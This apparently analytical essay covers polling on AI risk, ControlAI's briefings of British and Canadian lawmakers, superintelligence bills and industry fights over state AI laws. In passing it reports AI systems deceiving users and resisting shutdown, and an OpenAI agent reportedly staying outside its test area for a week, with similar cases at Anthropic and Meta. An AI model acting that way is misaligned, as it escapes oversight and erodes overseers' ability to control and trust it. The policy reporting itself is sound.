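The share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. This rise, soon after ChatGPT's release, was the biggest change in Pew Research Center's long-running survey series. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults and found that 50 percent were more concerned, 38 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 10 percent were more excited, according to a summary by the marketing publication MarketingProfs. The open letters and ChatGPT itself might explain the earlier rise, but sponsored videos from 2025 cannot,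 because they appeared two years later.

That series had levelled off by 2025, but others show opinion becoming more negative again. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025. The share expecting more good fell only from 38 to 34 percent. Most of the movement probably came from people who previously had no opinion, as that group shrank from 18 to 11 percent.

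Gallup's survey with Bentley University also lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In 2026, 52 percent of US adults chose that answer and 9 percent said AI does more good, so at most 39 percent said it does more harm. The middle option explains much of the gap between this figure and Quinnipiac's 55 percent. Among adults aged 18 to 29, however, the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. Younger people tend to use AI more, so familiarity has not reassured them.

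Polls differ on whether Americans view AI more positively or negatively. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), based on more than 2,036 interviews, found slightly more Americans excited than concerned, by 36 to 33 percent, with both shares up on the previous year. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), 44 percent called AI generally a bad thing and 35 percent a good one. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* reviews the research and concludes that the evidence on trends is mixed and varies between surveys. A rise in negative views since 2023 is still the best reading of the American data, because the clearest evidence for it comes from pollsters who repeated the same question, but the data don't support a single figure for its size.

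### Regulation, a pause and extinction

Public support for AI regulation is broad. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that 89 percent of people in the UK wanted an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. In Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, those who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with current rules by three to one.

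People can want AI regulation for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. When Civiqs asked Americans why they thought AI was unsafe, the main answers were inaccurate information, misuse by bad actors and a lack of control and regulation. A law on scams or chatbot errors could satisfy some of these people, and Leicht sees this as the risk of a general demand for regulation.

A pause has fewer supporters than regulation, but probably still a majority. In a poll that FLI published with its 2025 statement, 64 percent of US adults said that companies should not develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never develop it. FLI campaigns for that position, so an independent poll would be stronger evidence. Respondents also had to decide whether to rule out a technology that doesn't exist yet, and they might answer differently if a pause meant losing a product they use, or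 if they heard that China would carry on.

Poll results vary most on extinction. Longterm Wiki, which compiles survey results, cites a 2023 poll by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 59 percent of US adults supported making the risk of extinction from AI a priority. When Rethink Priorities asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 4 percent chose AI and 42 percent chose nuclear war. People can believe a danger deserves attention and still think several others are more pressing.

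Since December 2022, Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning nonprofit, has asked survey respondents to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years, without suggesting AI as an answer. It counts anyone who writes "AI", "robots" or "computers" as aware of the risk. In its latest survey, 34 percent of Americans gave one of these answers. That is a large share for an unprompted answer, but respondents have to name three events, and someone who puts AI third may think it very unlikely to cause extinction.

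People can also be aware of a danger without worrying about it. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) reports a survey of about 5,600 US adults, conducted for Rethink Priorities between February and April 2025. Worry about AI had increased since 2023, but most people still worried little or not at all. That low level of worry matters more to a legislator thinking about her next election than the 59 percent who called extinction a priority.

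### Did fear of losing control halve?

Some campaigners, citing the Seismic Foundation, say that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, but the published results give little reason to believe this. A fall that large would seriously weaken the hope that years of warnings were building a movement.

The 67 percent that Seismic Foundation announced in July 2025 was the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI. Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. A single survey cannot measure a two-year fall, so any earlier figure must have come from a different survey. In November 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, wrote that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60 percent across various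 polls. They had little reason to hide a collapse in concern, since their paper argues that warnings about extinction do not mobilise people.

Small changes in a question can easily produce a gap of that size. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85 percent of 1,509 US adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 were concerned about "loss of human oversight in AI use". Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69 percent of the same respondents were concerned about "AI dominating humans". Both figures include people who were only "somewhat concerned". The shares who were very or extremely concerned were 58 and 41 percent, respectively.

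The stronger evidence against extinction messages comes from a test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages on six themes and showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages. From each set, people chose the message most likely to make them act and the one least likely to, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, closely followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and worst or second-worst in most demographic groups.

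Forced choices like these show which message people prefer, but not how many would act on any of them. Even the lowest-ranked message might prompt enough people to act to matter, and the top-ranked one might prompt hardly any. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about their jobs rarely saw job loss as a political issue and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

PauseAI has started using jobs to introduce people to catastrophic risk, as in its 2026 campaign "AI is not just coming for your job". da Rui and Fournes estimate that the French chapter's part of the campaign generated more than 1,000 emails to decision-makers, along with demonstrations in three cities. Emails people actually sent are better evidence than survey answers, but PauseAI would need to run a similar campaign about extinction to know whether the focus on jobs made the difference.

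## How do lawmakers and executives come to take catastrophic AI risk seriously?

Many of the British lawmakers who now speak about catastrophic AI risk heard a campaigner explain it in a private meeting. The campaigner brought a list of eminent scientists and company chiefs who had already said the risk was real. AI executives often came across the idea much earlier, through books and friends, and several believed it before they founded their companies. Both groups have been readier to accept that the risk is real than to make sacrifices to reduce it.

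### From a cold email to a public statement

ControlAI had no contacts in the British Parliament when it began briefing members in late 2024. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez first looked for people with a known interest in AI, which was slow, and then started writing to members without an introduction. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) recalls that this worked better than she expected. She followed up relentlessly, and some members thanked her for it.

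A briefing takes about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. They explain the danger, answer questions and ask the member to support a short public statement. They also try to ask which colleagues might be interested. Signatories note that Nobel laureates and AI company chiefs want the risk of extinction treated as a global priority. They add that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and call on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. Early on, staffers and MPs who saw the text predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

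By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 members of the Commons, the Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and about one in three of them backed the campaign. The number of supporters passed 100 in December 2025 and reached 125 in early May 2026. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the number as more than 125 at the end of July.

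In a second account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez says support grew faster after the first 40 or 50 names, as supporters introduced colleagues and signing began to feel less risky. The 2025 totals fit that description, with roughly 25 supporters in the first six months and 75 in the next seven. After that the pace fell to about five a month. By then ControlAI was also spending time helping supporters with debates and amendments, but it may have run through the members who were easiest to convince.

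A single ControlAI employee has repeated the approach in Canada. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, reports briefing more than 135 Canadian lawmakers since July 2025, and over 40 parliamentarians publicly support a Canadian statement. If most of those 40 had a briefing, the success rate is close to the early British one, so the method probably doesn't depend on one gifted advocate or on how the British Parliament works.

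### What lawmakers had not known

Between 80 and 85 percent of the parliamentarians García Martínez met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using ChatGPT for small jobs such as help with a speech. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mostly on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Members were very surprised to learn that AI systems can deceive users or resist being shut down without being programmed to. One assumed that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks.

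García Martínez found that if she simply told lawmakers that AI might cause extinction, they asked how, and she had to prove an outlandish claim as a stranger. So she handed them the 2023 statement on extinction risk and let them read the signatures. Lawmakers, evidently, also respond to cues from elites. Some objected that company chiefs exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investment. She answered by pointing to scientists with less to gain and to employees who had given up valuable shares to speak out.

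She also took recent newspaper articles to meetings, and members often asked to keep them. She showed members a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87 percent of Britons wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. Members have to choose among many issues, and she found them more willing to engage with one that their constituents seemed to care about. Public opinion therefore helps make even private briefings persuasive.

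A member's party made less difference than she had expected. It mattered more whether the member had studied computing, had worked on problems that need countries to cooperate, like climate change, or had a child working in the technology industry.

Members who accept the warning don't all draw the same conclusion. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who has led the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that companies were racing towards superintelligence while admitting that it could threaten humanity. She could not believe how far she had to scroll through the news to find the attack on Hugging Face. But her idea of success included heavy investment in Britain's own AI capabilities as well as guardrails on superintelligence. More British AI might reduce dependence on American companies, but it could also add a competitor to the race.

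### How the campaign compares with others

In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza and a co-author compare ControlAI's results with those of eight other British campaigns. They are not independent of ControlAI, since both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include ControlAI staff. ControlAI also commented on their draft. Both writers disclose this and invite criticism.

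By one count, ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year with roughly three parliamentary staff, which puts it near the top of the comparison. It started with none of the advantages examined, such as politically connected founders or a celebrity supporter, and its issue was new to almost everyone in Parliament.

| Campaign | Support gained | Time | Parliamentary staff | MPs per year | Main method |
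|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (AI, 2024) | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | About 35 | Private briefings |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature, 2020) | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | 1 to 2 | About 35 | Pressure from constituents |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum, 2011) | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3 to 5 | About 87 | Public pressure and local referendums |
| The Big Ask (climate law, 2005) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10 to 20 | About 118 | Mass letter-writing and a coalition |

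ControlAI looks less exceptional when we count only MPs. Of the 125 legislators who supported it, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures, and the other 93 were split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords. It therefore gained about 35 MPs a year, the same as Zero Hour and less than half the rate of the People's Pledge. Zero Hour had fewer parliamentary staff than ControlAI, but it also had 75,000 registered supporters and a cause that Parliament had already accepted.

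The Big Ask, a campaign by the environmental group Friends of the Earth, is the best example in the comparison for advocates of mass mobilization. It got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. The MPs only had to sign a parliamentary motion, which was easy to do, but the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch and Parliament passed it in 2008. lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that the campaigns in their set that changed the law or the constitution had also built grassroots support. They chose only well-known and fairly successful campaigns, so their comparison can't be used to estimate how often campaigns collect signatures and then stall.

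ControlAI also runs a small mass campaign. British subscribers to its mailing list have used its tools to send politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza and a co-author estimate led directly to between five and ten signatures, or at least 1,000 emails per signature. About half of the politicians who weren't already supporters when they took a meeting went on to sign. But the emails took little staff time, and García Martínez thinks they made members more willing to meet her. Briefings are clearly the better way to collect signatures, but a member facing a difficult vote may care more about the emails.

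### From signatures to a bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP from Leeds, signed the statement and in March 2026 proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government has since rejected the idea of a "kill switch".

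On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, it would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, with fines or prison for offenders, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. The bill defines superintelligent AI as a system that could seriously damage national security by overriding or evading the human authorities in charge. Because it would be unsafe to wait for a system to demonstrate that ability, the bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors". How much of today's AI research the bill reached would depend heavily on what counted as a precursor.

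The bill is unlikely to become law. Sobel used a procedure that lets an ordinary MP briefly argue for a new law, and such bills very rarely pass without government support. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported on the day the bill was introduced that ministers would not back it, though they were exploring narrower measures on national security. Its second reading was due on 13 November, and Mondaq's lawyers expected it to make little further progress.

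MPs also use these bills to put pressure on ministers, and Sobel's has been more useful for that. Three days after he introduced it, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service among them. A ban is a much bigger demand than the regulation that 93 members at Westminster had endorsed by May. Even if the two groups only partly overlap, many politicians were willing to go beyond a vague commitment.

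In November, Ben Lake led the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber, according to Davies (2026), *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*. Lake, an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, already supported ControlAI's campaign. A Commons select committee then called for an AI Safety and Security Bill. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee wants a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training. The committee had heard from developers and from former employees who criticised the industry's safety culture. ControlAI may have helped bring this about, but the committee's hearings and the summer's AI incidents could have led to a similar report without it.

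### Changing minds or helping allies?

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff, argues that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already share their aims rather than change anyone's mind. Legislators have more goals than time, so lobbyists supply these allies with research, political intelligence and labour. This help makes allies more active on the issue, but opponents have no use for it.

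Much of what happened in Westminster fits this theory. ControlAI wrote Sobel a bill that he would have struggled to produce with a handful of staff. An MP who opened a debate on AI in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI for helping him prepare (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A peer who called for an international ban the following month told the Lords he had been worried since he read a book called *The Silicon Idol* as a young man (Parallel Parliament, 2026), so nobody had to persuade him.

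Hall and Deardorff's theory explains the first signatures less well. Most of the members García Martínez met knew too little about AI to have a settled position, so they were neither allies nor opponents, and she gave them a new belief. But members chose whether to meet her, and those who did were presumably more open to the message than those who ignored her emails. We therefore can't infer from her success rate how the rest of Parliament would respond.

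Economists have tested more directly whether information changes what officials do. *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini, reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs after seeing the results. In the other, telling mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

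This is much stronger evidence than a tally of signatures, because the researchers chose at random who received the information and then checked what the municipalities did. It also shows that ignorance can be an obstacle to policy. But reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and have no organised opponents, and a mayor can simply send them. Even then, the evidence did not lead most of the mayors who heard it to adopt the policy. A backbencher who learns about superintelligence has no comparable action to take, and an AI law would face determined opposition from a wealthy industry, so information alone is likely to have a smaller effect.

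### Two prime ministers

Rishi Sunak's government took up catastrophic AI risk in the spring of 2023, after hearing about it from a small circle of technologists. In April Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay in the *Financial Times* urging governments to slow the race to "God-like AI". In May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street, and the official account listed existential threats among the risks they discussed. By June he had announced a global summit on AI safety and put Hogarth in charge of a government taskforce on advanced AI.

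The UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration recognising AI's potential for catastrophic harm. The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Persuading a few leaders got these results within months, with very little involvement from voters. But Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said he would not rush to regulate, and companies remained free to decide whether to cooperate with the institute's tests.

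The Labour government that replaced Sunak's in 2024 had promised binding rules but did not introduce them. As late as November 2025, a minister told the Lords that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and then pointed to existing regulation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By the following spring, ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office and more than 150 parliamentarians. But ministers were hearing mostly from the industry. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted 314 meetings between ministers at the science and technology department and AI companies or their allies, and none with ControlAI.

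Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 with little apparent interest in AI. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that the world was at a "tipping point" and promised to make AI safety the priority of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants an international agreement under which people can step in when AI goes wrong, developers report incidents, and independent experts check how companies manage the risks. He did not propose a ban on superintelligence.

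Shortly before Burnham's warning, a cyberattack, which he said AI tools had enabled, disrupted the department that pays benefits. Then, on 29 November, the AI Security Institute wrote to him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it stressed that this was highly uncertain. The journalist Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks it took both events to get Burnham "truly exercised". Burnham gave some of the credit to his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, for improving everyone's understanding of the issue. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that Burnham had needed persuading to give an AI minister a seat in the cabinet.

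Burnham's change of mind owes something to the elite persuasion of 2023, which produced a body of government experts. Three years later, a prime minister from another party trusted that body's warning. But Narayan had already described the summer's incidents to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), and the government still declined to support Sobel's bill the next day. The institute's letter probably had more effect because it arrived just after an attack that ordinary people could see.

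### Executives who believed and raced

Several founders of leading AI companies did not need to be briefed on catastrophic AI risk. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told a LessWrong interviewer the following year that AI was his number one risk for the century. Altman wrote on his blog in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and helped start OpenAI later that year. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company focused on safety.

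Altman explained his reasoning in a private email to Elon Musk in May 2015, which became public through their later legal dispute. He thought that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. Because the email was private, it is hard to dismiss as advertising for investors. His reasoning also fits Grace's game, where a player who expects the other to build does better by building too. More warnings won't change a company's decision to build unless they also change what it expects its rivals to do.

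In 2023, the respected scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a public statement on extinction risk from AI, as did Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. The three executives had already been thinking about the danger for years, so the statement was probably less useful for persuading them than for persuading politicians.

Employees have more leverage over executives than outside scientists do, because AI companies depend on specialists who are hard to replace. It is also hard for executives to claim that these employees don't understand the technology. In July 2026, staff called for a slower race in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". When Sanders and Casar proposed to ban superintelligence in September, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said in a statement reported by the Los Angeles Times that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an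 existential catastrophe for humanity". Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's models safe, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

The companies' own incidents were a different kind of warning. Ahmed notes that in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agent had reportedly been outside its test area for a week before the company realised. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar behaviour by their models. By September Altman, Amodei and Musk were all calling for more government oversight, and Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must pace its progress. Its title closely echoed the staff letter, but we can't tell how much the letter influenced him, because the incidents happened in the same months and he had believed in the risk for years. Asking for regulation also commits a company to less than slowing down on its own would, and some companies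 have withdrawn earlier safety pledges.

### Agreement without action

García Martínez thinks the main problem is still ignorance. She quotes Mass_Driver, the pseudonym of an advocate in Washington who was shocked by how many congressional offices were unaware of basic facts about AI safety. At least five offices, including some belonging to Judiciary Committee members, were very surprised that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. One member of Congress did not know that people cannot simply look inside a language model and see how it works. Mass_Driver estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and wanted the ratio reversed.

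These meetings took place in late 2024 and early 2025, and many offices must have learned something from the incidents of 2026. The argument still has force, because a legislator can't act on a danger she has never heard of, and briefings are cheap compared with an election campaign. But an advocate who spends every day informing people will mostly notice what those people don't know. Other obstacles appear only after a briefing has made someone aware of the danger. One British parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what to do, adding, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now brings up practical next steps earlier in the conversation.

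A member of the European Parliament gave PauseAI a different reason for holding back, saying that she agreed with the group but needed public support. PauseAI exists to build that support, so the remark suits its case, and the member may partly have been ending the meeting politely. García Martínez warns that politicians rarely tell campaigners to their face that an idea is stupid, which is why she counts signatures and introductions instead of compliments. If the member meant what she said, though, another briefing would not help, and she would need to hear from her voters.

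## Does industry lose its advantage when voters are watching?

Business tends to get the rules it wants on issues that voters ignore, and loses some of that advantage when they start paying attention. Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) made the best-known case for this. AI policy since 2024 fits his theory only in part. Companies have lost some very visible fights but have often regained some of what they lost in negotiations that few people followed.

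### How companies win quiet fights

Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In a hostile takeover, a buyer takes control of a company against its managers' wishes. The managers of large firms got the rules they favoured in all four countries, whichever parties were in power.

Managers' advantage starts with voters' indifference. A politician wins no votes by spending months mastering takeover law if voters have never heard of it. She still needs to know what a rule would do, so she tends to defer to managers, who know more than anyone else about how companies work. Governments also put managers on the committees that draft the rules. Reporters have little reason to learn a subject that bores their readers, so they rely on executives for explanations and quotes. In Culpepper's account, this expertise and access give managers more influence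 than campaign donations do.

The Dutch Peters Committee of 1997 shows how business can benefit from helping to write recommendations on corporate governance. A former chief executive chaired the committee, which included company and stock exchange representatives but no unions. It made forty voluntary recommendations, which Dutch companies largely ignored. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of Culpepper's book, explains that he counts this as a success for managers because their main aim was to keep their defences against takeovers, which an unenforceable code did not threaten.

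When voters start to care about an issue, politicians can gain by taking a side and journalists have a reason to learn the details. Companies keep their expertise, but more people check what they say. Culpepper's example is executive pay, which angered the public in a way that takeover law never did.

Companies can also learn to campaign in public. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes how Swiss business groups helped turn voters against an inheritance tax by arguing that it would kill small firms. But business groups lost Swiss votes on executive pay and immigration even when they were united. Companies are weaker still when they disagree, because governments can play them off against one another. This matters for AI because people at Anthropic and OpenAI have funded opposing political groups.

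### Why the larger side may not organise

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a few companies can out-organise millions of people. Suppose a safety law would cost five AI companies $100 million each and be worth $10 to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $1 billion, twice what the companies would lose. Each company could easily justify hiring lobbyists, but hardly anyone would give up an evening for $10, especially since they would get the benefit anyway if others did the work.

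People have much more at stake if AI might kill them, but they are still tempted to leave the work to others, because one more letter barely changes the chance that a law passes, and the law protects people who never wrote. Olson thought that large groups usually have to offer members something that outsiders don't get. Companionship may be enough of an incentive in a local PauseAI group, but it won't be for millions of worried voters.

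### AI's rank among voters' concerns

Very few Americans name AI when asked for the country's most important problem. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* figures for autumn 2026, 1 percent gave an answer that Gallup files under the advancement of computers or technology, while 26 percent named government, 17 percent the cost of living and 9 percent immigration. Gallup has no separate category for AI, and someone afraid of losing a job to it might answer "unemployment", so the true share could be somewhat higher.

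That 1 percent seems inconsistent with the exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The difference probably comes from the questions. Gallup's respondents have to think of a problem themselves, while the exit poll named AI and let voters call several issues "major". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) similarly reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most crucial issue. Many voters now consider AI when they vote, but few rank it as their top issue.

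A large majority can therefore have little effect on an election. A legislator might win her seat by 55,000 votes to 45,000, with 80 percent of her voters, or 44,000 people, wanting AI regulation. If she votes against it and 1 percent of those 44,000 switch to her opponent, her lead falls from 10,000 to 9,120. She would lose only if more than 5,000 of them, or about 11 percent, switched. They would also have to know how she voted and believe her opponent would do better.

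### What a few emails can do

Legislators can't see how many of their voters would switch, so they guess from signs such as letters and calls. *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) tested whether such signs change legislators' votes. Groups supporting a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire had constituents email some state legislators, whom Daniel Bergan had chosen at random. The emails raised support in a key vote by roughly 20 percentage points. Bergan and Richard Cole later ran a similar experiment in Michigan with phone calls about a bill against school bullying, and found an effect of about 12 points.

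These experiments are much better evidence than surveys in which congressional staff say that constituents matter, because random selection means campaigners didn't write mainly to legislators who already agreed. Smoking restrictions also had organised opponents, unlike the tax reminder letters in the Brazilian experiment. So a small group can move votes on an issue that hardly anyone would call the country's most important problem.

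The effect would probably be smaller in Congress. A member of the New Hampshire House represents a few thousand people and has almost no staff, so a handful of emails stands out. A member of the US House represents more than 700,000 and gets mass emails all the time. An AI company also has far more money to respond with than the opponents of a state smoking law probably had.

### Test one: the attempt to bar state AI laws

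In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. This was an attempt at federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law. The industry said companies could not cope with different rules in every state. Its trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

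Leicht credits a revolt on the populist right, with Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn as its public faces, and thinks PauseAI's contribution was tiny by comparison. Senators believed the opposition was genuine, and supporters of the ban had no good answer to it. Officials from both parties in many states also objected to losing their powers.

This was a clear defeat for the industry, but it supports Culpepper's theory only loosely. The theory is about salience to the average voter, who had probably never heard of the moratorium, even though it got a lot of attention from activists, state officials and conservative media. The margin also exaggerates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, who had led the Senate effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed.

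The industry's allies soon tried again. Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reported in November that Republicans were circulating new language. The following June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a proposal for a shorter, three-year freeze. Two Broadband Breakfast articles, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), are the sources for most of the other attempts below.

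| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban in the budget bill | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| November 2025 | New language for another bill | Congress did not pass it |
| December 2025 | Executive order creating a task force to sue states and withholding some broadband money | In force, but it cannot repeal a state law |
| March 2026 | White House plan for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not enacted it |
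| June 2026 | Three-year freeze in a House draft | 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a freeze of this kind |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act clause barring new state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Lori Trahan, a co-author, now wants stronger state laws to survive |

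The industry has yet to win a pre-emption vote in Congress, but it has done better in less visible places. The White House letter helped stop Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both went to court over the broad AI law that Colorado passed in 2024. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Connecticut's governor, however, signed a broad AI law even though CCIA had asked him to veto it.

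State officials fight hardest for their power to protect children, consumers and workers. In November 2026 the National Governors Association called for the federal government to handle national and international risks while states govern everyday uses, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia takes a similar view of catastrophic risks that cross state lines, though he opposes a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The coalition that defeated the 2025 ban might therefore accept a federal law that overrides state rules on catastrophic risk. Whether that would reduce safety depends on how strong the federal rules are.

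### Test two: two bills in California

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and undergo independent audits. The state's attorney general could have sued developers whose models caused catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Hollywood actors and some AI company employees supported it, and Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

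The bill passed both chambers comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. The fight drew a lot of attention in Silicon Valley but probably little elsewhere. Polls from the two sides gave opposite results, which often happens when few respondents have a settled opinion. Newsom could disappoint the bill's supporters at little electoral risk, and the industry won, as Culpepper's theory would predict.

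Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. One of its leaders, the prominent AI scientist Fei-Fei Li, had criticised SB 1047. The group recommended more transparency, whereas a similar committee in the Netherlands helped managers avoid binding rules. Wiener drew on the Californian group's work for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

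Ordinary voters had not obviously become more interested in the meantime. The industry was divided, with Anthropic in favour and several trade groups against, and the new bill required much less, dropping the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and most of the legal liability. Safety advocates got a law on an issue that drew little public attention, mainly through experts and negotiation, which counts in favour of elite persuasion. But companies gave up little, since several had already promised to publish the kind of safety frameworks the law requires.

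### Test three: New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act by wide margins in June 2025. Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes had written it, with support from AI safety groups and researchers. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to reject or weaken it. Probably few New Yorkers followed the dispute.

Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it the following year. New York governors often bargain this way, after the legislature has voted in public. The agreed version closely followed California's law and dropped a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents,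 compared with 15 days in California, and created a state office to oversee developers.

Both sides could claim something, but the industry gained most between the vote and the signature. By then, legislators had already earned any credit for voting yes. A voter who read in June that New York had passed a tough AI law would have had to follow the negotiations for another six months to learn how much of it had been cut.

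### Industry money in the midterms

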